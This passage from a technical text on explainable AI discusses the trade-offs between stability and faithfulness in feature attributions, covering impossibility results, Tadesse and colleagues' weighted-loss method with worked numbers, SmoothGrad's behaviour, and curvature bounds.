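For some purposes, stability and faithfulness provably conflict. Suppose a model accepts an application if a single feature $x$ is at most $-1$ or at least 1, and the applicant can change $x$ by up to 1.2. She wants an attribution whose sign gives a direction that would get her accepted. At $x = -0.5$, only lowering $x$ works, because raising it to 1 would take a change of 1.5, so the attribution must be negative. By the same reasoning, it must be positive at $x = 0.5$.

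If the attribution changes continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere in between. But at every point in between, the applicant can reach acceptance in at least one direction, so a zero attribution fails to show her a change that would work. More computation cannot fix this. The problem is easier if the explanation may list several changes. Both directions work between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, so the explanation never has to switch from one to the other at a single point.

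*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, and a stable one stays the same across separately trained models, rather than across nearby inputs. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which is that equally good models can rely on different features. If two detectors always agree, for example, one model can read only detector 1 and an equally good model only detector 2. A faithful ranking puts the detector that the model reads first, so a ranking that is the same for both models must be wrong about one of them or leave the detectors tied.

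The paper also analyses ways to compromise, including explaining a whole ensemble of models. If the ensemble contains equal numbers of both kinds of model, averaging their attributions gives each detector equal credit. This tie is stable and correctly shows that the data don't favour either detector, but it doesn't describe any single model. A lender that has to justify one model's decision would still need an explanation of that model.

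### Choosing the balance directly

Methods such as SmoothGrad and LIME let the user adjust the width of the neighbourhood, but its effect on stability and faithfulness is hard to predict. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, compute the explanation that gives the best balance instead. They assign a loss to each desired property, let the user weight the losses, and minimise the total. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and explanations $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the version with faithfulness and stability is

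$$\lambda_F \sum_n \|w_n - \nabla f(x_n)\|^2 + \lambda_R \sum_{n,n'} S_{nn'}\, \|w_n - w_{n'}\|^2,$$

where $S_{nn'}$ says how similar two inputs are. The first sum is low when every explanation is close to the gradient, and the second is low when similar inputs have similar explanations. Users can add terms that favour short explanations or similar values for neighbouring pixels.

If all inputs count as equally similar, with $S_{nn'} = 1$, the solution has a simple form:

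$$w_n = \bar g + \frac{\lambda_F}{\lambda_F + 2N\lambda_R}\,\big(\nabla f(x_n) - \bar g\big),$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient. The best compromise pulls every gradient towards the average by the same proportion. For two inputs with slopes of 11 and $-9$ and weights of 0.5 each, the explanations are 3 and $-1$.

| Explanations | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
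| 11 and −9 | 0 | 800 | 400 |
| 3 and −1 | 128 | 32 | 80 |
| 1 and 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with SmoothGrad and LIME on polynomial, periodic and exponential functions. The common methods often missed the best balance between stability and faithfulness, and for some functions a different neighbourhood width made both worse. Two of the functions show how SmoothGrad can lose faithfulness without becoming more stable. The slope of $x^3$ is $3x^2$, and averaging over noise with standard deviation $\delta$ turns it into $3x^2 + 3\delta^2$. Every explanation moves away from the gradient by the same amount, so the explanations differ from one another as much as before. For $e^x$, averaging multiplies every slope by $e^{\delta^2/2}$, which is 1.65 when $\delta = 1$. The stability loss then rises to 2.7 times its original value, and the faithfulness loss rises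 too.

This doesn't contradict the smoothing theorems of Yeh and colleagues. Their bound on sensitivity uses the average over the neighbourhood, which for $e^x$ is higher than the value at the input. They also judge faithfulness by larger changes to the input, for which a smoothed gradient can be more accurate. Under Tadesse and colleagues' main measure, the plain gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, so even the zero gradient of the saturated alarm would get a perfect score, and any smoothing that changes the gradient counts as a loss of faithfulness.

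The method from Tadesse and colleagues ran quickly when the inputs were few and known in advance. On functions with few features, it took close to 0.00 seconds for each setting of the weights, compared with 0.13 for LIME and 0.39 for SmoothGrad. An earlier method that blends existing explanations took 33 seconds, and one that searches with a genetic algorithm took 41. Tadesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't yet scale well.

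For inputs that arrive later, they treat the gradients at other inputs as noisy measurements of a smoothly varying explanation and estimate that explanation with Gaussian process regression, a standard way to fit smooth functions. With a ResNet-50 image network, they used gradients from up to 1,000 other images. As they added images, the results approached those obtained when all the inputs are known in advance.

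The weights are also harder to interpret than they seem, because their effect depends on the number of inputs, $N$. In the formula above, $\lambda_R$ is multiplied by $2N$ because the stability loss sums over pairs of inputs. With equal weights and two inputs, each explanation keeps a fifth of its gradient's difference from the average gradient, but with 1,000 inputs it keeps only 1/2,001. A user who explains many inputs with the same weights would get almost identical explanations for all of them, unless she rescales the losses or counts only nearby inputs as similar.

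The best balance depends on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but answered "what if" questions better with stable ones.

### Proof, budget or test?

The conflicts differ in what it would take to remove them.

| Conflict | Source | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No list of attributions matches every removal | Proof, for models with interactions | Extra terms for groups of features |
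| Complete, linear attributions can't reveal the response to nearby changes | Proof, for flexible classes of models | Running the model on those changes |
| No continuous attribution always gives a direction that works | Proof, for some models | A list of several changes |
| Sampled attributions vary from run to run | Budget | More model runs |
| Smoothing makes a gradient map less faithful | Test | Testing the changes that matter to the user |

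One explanation can still be stable, quick to compute and faithful for a particular model. If the curvature near an input is at most $L$, the gradient's prediction for a change of length $s$ is off by at most $Ls^2/2$. With $L = 0.1$, moving the input by 0.1 changes the gradient by at most 0.01, and the gradient predicts the effect of a change of length 1 to within 0.05. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass.

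Yeh and colleagues derive similar bounds and show that adversarial training discourages high curvature. On an ordinary digit network, the gradient had a sensitivity of 2.32 and an infidelity of 2.42. On an adversarially trained one, these were 0.21 and 0.36. The lower infidelity may partly reflect smaller changes in the network's output, because halving a model's output cuts infidelity to a quarter without improving any explanation. Dividing infidelity by the average squared change in output removes this effect of scale.
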